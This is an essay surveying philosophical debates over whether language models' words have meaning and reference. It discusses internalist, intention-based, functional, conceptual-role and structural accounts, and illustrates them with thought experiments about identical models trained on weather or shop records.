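Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from the internalist side, which looks for meaning mainly in the speaker's mind. They accept the argument for a narrow class of expressions but object to extending it to all language. Names fit the argument best, because a name like "Peano" has a bearer at the start of the chain. Chomsky, the best-known internalist, gave examples where it is hard to say what the chain would lead back to. A book can weigh a pound and also exist in ten translations, but no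 single object on a shelf does both. Such examples are a good reason not to treat every word like a name, but they don't show that a history contributes nothing to words like "rain" or "tiger", which refer to things people can encounter in the world.

### Does reference require an intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give the most detailed case for an intention requirement. Suppose Sita sees something caught in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally assumes she is talking about one. Most people would still judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat her word referred to, even though her listeners reasonably interpreted it differently.

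The requirement also extends to words that aren't ambiguous. Any string of letters could have had a different meaning under different conventions, so a speaker has to connect with one set of conventions. This doesn't take conscious thought. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a speaker has the necessary intention if a concept explains her use of the word. Someone who names her aardvark "Peano" has a new concept, and that concept, not her old one of the mathematician, explains her use of the name when she calls the animal.

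They give several reasons why language models can't have even implicit intentions of this kind. Software cuts text into fragments that often aren't meaningful units and replaces each with a number. The model then learns which numbers follow which. The same method works for proteins or brain scans, so nothing in it identifies the data as language. The numbers for "bat" are also the same whichever kind of bat the writer meant.

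This last point is true only of the input. As the model processes a sentence, it adjusts the numbers that represent each word based on the words around it. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study by Andy Coenen and colleagues, who found that BERT's vectors for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different senses. A model that writes "Kim won't eat the kiwi" may therefore be in a state associated with the fruit rather than the bird, though this doesn't settle whether that state amounts to an intention.

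Mandelkern and Linzen agree that reference may require some intention. But they argue that a speaker need not intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, because Luke's beliefs fit Gödel. At most, Luke needs an implicit intention to use the name as his community does. Young children apparently manage this without being able to say anything about communities or reference. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can do it too, and warn against holding them to a higher standard than children.

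Hattiangadi and Schoubye also describe a case very close to Nissani's. Suppose the people who wrote the training text spoke English*, which has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If all else stayed the same, including the text's statistics, the model would learn the same weights and give the same answers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this case against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who hold that a model's output inherits meaning from its data partly because the model is causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible. A photocopy of a book keeps the book's meaning in a similar way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the model is sensitive only to statistics that happen to accompany intelligible text.

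This is a fair objection to that account, but it doesn't show that the output is meaningless. Oscar, too, would have had the same thoughts and said the same things if the liquid around him had been XYZ. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that Oscar, unlike the model, has intentions. But something must make an intention to talk about rain an intention about rain. If the speaker's past dealings with rain do this, then history fixes what intentions are about, and we need a reason why it could do so for a mind and not for a model.

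Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the meaning people find in a model's output is "ersatz" and comes from readers pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Both accept that people can learn a good deal from this pretence. If they are right, the same printed "dax" has no meaning of its own, and readers in each town supply one.

### Functions instead of intentions

Mollo and Millière take a position between these views. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they don't claim that models understand language or have minds, only that some internal states could be about things in the world. They also ask for more than a word with the right ancestry. Their 2026 account of the final version gives two conditions for this *referential grounding*:

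1. The state carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long and indirect chain.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information helped the system to persist or reproduce.

A model trained only on the weather records meets the first condition. Reading "dax" puts it in a state that it enters only if the record keeper reported a wet day, so the state carries information about the weather through the keeper. People also rely on such chains when they learn about quarks or ancient cities from books. In the model trained on the shop records, the same state carries information about the shop.

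The second condition is harder to meet, since training on text keeps whatever helps to predict the next word, whether or not it is true of the weather. Mollo and Millière answer mainly by pointing to the feedback that developers give models for accuracy, which can select a state because it helps the model give true answers. In the weather town, raters would approve an answer because it matched the sky, and in the shop town because it matched the shop door. Even if the approvals came in the same pattern, the model's states would have different functions in the two towns, because training would have selected them for different reasons.

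What training selects for then depends on what the raters check. If they compare answers with the old record book instead of looking outside, it selects for agreement with the book. Even raters who look outside can reward only what they believe is true. Defenders of this kind of theory would probably reply that a function can depend on the cases that explain its success, and that raters' beliefs are usually useful because they are correct.

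Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Researchers have trained models only to predict legal moves in a board game and found that the models encode the positions of the pieces. Changing this encoding changes the moves the model predicts. Training plausibly selected this encoding because it tracks the board, since the last move alone doesn't reveal which moves are legal. The weather records are a much weaker case because the next word depends only on the previous one, so a model can predict as well as possible without representing anything beyond the words.

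Even a state that meets both conditions may not be about what we expect. Mollo and Millière allow that a model's contents could be "alien", because its training rewards it for tracking features of the world other than those that matter to us. When the keeper mistakenly writes "dax" on a dry day, the model's state matches the keeper's report rather than the weather, so it might represent something like "the keeper reported a wet day". Feedback from people who look at the sky would help exclude that reading, because they would disapprove of an answer that repeated the keeper's mistake.

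A thermostat also seems to pass the test, since its designers chose its metal strip because it bends with the temperature. This is an objection only if referential grounding amounts to understanding, which Mollo and Millière deny. Cojocariu rejects their account more fundamentally and treats grounding as something organisms achieve by dealing with a world that matters to them. On that view, a function that comes from a developer's training goals cannot provide grounding, however accurate the model's output is.

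### Meaning as a place in a network

The arguments so far treat reference as essential to meaning. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of meaning lies instead in a concept's *conceptual role*, which includes what follows from the concept and what counts as evidence for it. People understand "unicorn", for example, although there are no unicorns. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that language models probably capture important parts of meaning. To find out whether a model does, we should examine how its internal states relate to one another, not just its training data.

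Logical words suit this theory best. To mean "and" by a word, a speaker arguably need only infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer each of them from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, with high and low voltages in place of true and false, so the pattern expresses "and" only if A and B are already statements. They rely here on their earlier conclusion that a model's outputs aren't statements, so their objection adds little for anyone not already persuaded by the argument about intentions.

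If meaning is conceptual role, then two languages with the same structure share that meaning. In this sense, the visitor with the thousand records has learned everything "dax" means and lacks only its reference. But "wet day" and "closed shop" don't mean the same thing. Translating a weather record as a note about a shop would be a bad mistake, and a theory of meaning should imply that.

A defender can reply that a two-word language has almost no conceptual roles to compare. In English, "wet" and "closed" have very different roles, since "wet" is connected with umbrellas, rivers and laundry, and "closed" with locks, staff and opening hours. The townspeople have these connections in their heads even though they record only "blick" and "dax". They mean different things by "dax" because it plays different roles in their thoughts, and a model trained on the records acquires only the small part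 of those roles that the records reflect. Text in a whole language would reflect much more.

The reply is partly right, but it doesn't cover Nissani's ants, whose entire language matches ours, including every connection that shows up in words. One could say, as Gilbert Harman did, that a concept's role includes its links to perception and action. The weather keeper writes "dax" after seeing rain and the shop's observer writes it after finding the door locked, so the roles differ. But a text-only model has neither link, so it would share neither community's full meaning.

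Ned Block preferred to divide meaning into two parts, a conceptual role in the head and a reference that depends partly on the world. Oscar and his counterpart share the conceptual role of "water" but refer to different things with it, and the same can be true of the two models. This division fits the two-towns case well, but anyone who accepts it must give up the idea that meaning is only conceptual role.

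### The charge of holism

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised another objection. If a word's meaning depends on all its connections, then changing any connection changes the meaning of every word linked to it. Two people with different beliefs about penguins would never mean the same thing by "penguin", and all of a model's words would change meaning with each training step.

The usual answer is that meanings can be *similar* without being identical, which seems reasonable because people evidently get by with slightly different concepts. But similar patterns in the records need not reflect similar meanings. Suppose a third town also records the weather, using "blick" for dry and "dax" for wet, in a much rainier climate. There a dry day follows a dry day with probability 0.3 and follows a wet day with probability 0.2. Judged by the pattern of the records, "dax" in the first weather town is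 identical in meaning to "dax" in the shop town and quite unlike "dax" in the rainy town. Yet the two weather towns mean the same thing by the word and differ only in how often it rains, while the shop town means something else.

Limiting a word's role to a few defining connections doesn't solve the problem. If the only defining connection is that no day is both blick and dax, the two words have the same role in all the weather towns, but they also have it in the shop town, as would any other pair of opposites. A defender would also need a principled way to separate the connections that define a word from ordinary beliefs about its subject, and Quine doubted that there is one.

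Richer texts would make the example less extreme, since people in both weather towns would mention umbrellas and people in the shop town would mention locks. Conceptual role would then usually be a good guide to whether two communities are talking about the same thing. But the rainy town shows that conceptual role can't be what makes them do so.

### Five positions on two identical models

Søgaard's 2025 survey finds five positions in this debate. They give different answers about the model trained in the weather town and its exact copy trained in the shop town:

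| Position | What "dax" means in the two models |
|---|---|
| Models have no semantics | nothing in either; readers supply the meaning |
| Models have inferential semantics only | the same inferential meaning in both, and no reference |
| Models have both kinds, with reference based on structural similarity | the same inferential meaning; the structure fits wet days and closed shops equally well |
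| Models have both kinds, with reference based on chains of use | the same inferential meaning; wet days in one, closed shops in the other |
| Only chatbots trained on feedback refer | no reference before the feedback; afterwards, wet days in one and closed shops in the other |

Søgaard assigns the view that models have no semantics to Searle and to Bender and Koller, and the view that they have only inferential semantics to Piantadosi and Hill and to Baggio and Murphy. Mandelkern and Linzen rely on chains of use. Patrick Butlin argues that chatbots can refer although plain language models can't. Mollo and Millière's main argument also fits Butlin's position, though they think prediction alone may sometimes be enough for reference.

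The two towns are the hardest case for the view that reference depends on structural similarity, which Søgaard defended earlier by arguing that text and perception have nearly the same structure. If a model's word refers to whatever its structure matches, "dax" refers to both wet days and closed shops, or to neither. Defenders can reply that such an exact match never happens with a real language, but even a small chance of one shows that similarity isn't what makes a word refer to one thing rather than another. Similarly, a portrait of one twin depicts the twin who sat for it, even if it looks just like the other.

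Søgaard now favours a sixth position, in which both internal structure and outside causes support reference. This explains the towns example better than structure alone, because when the structure fits two subjects equally well, the history of the records can determine which one the words refer to. Structure still matters because it distinguishes a model that can draw inferences about the weather from a toy that only rolls a die.
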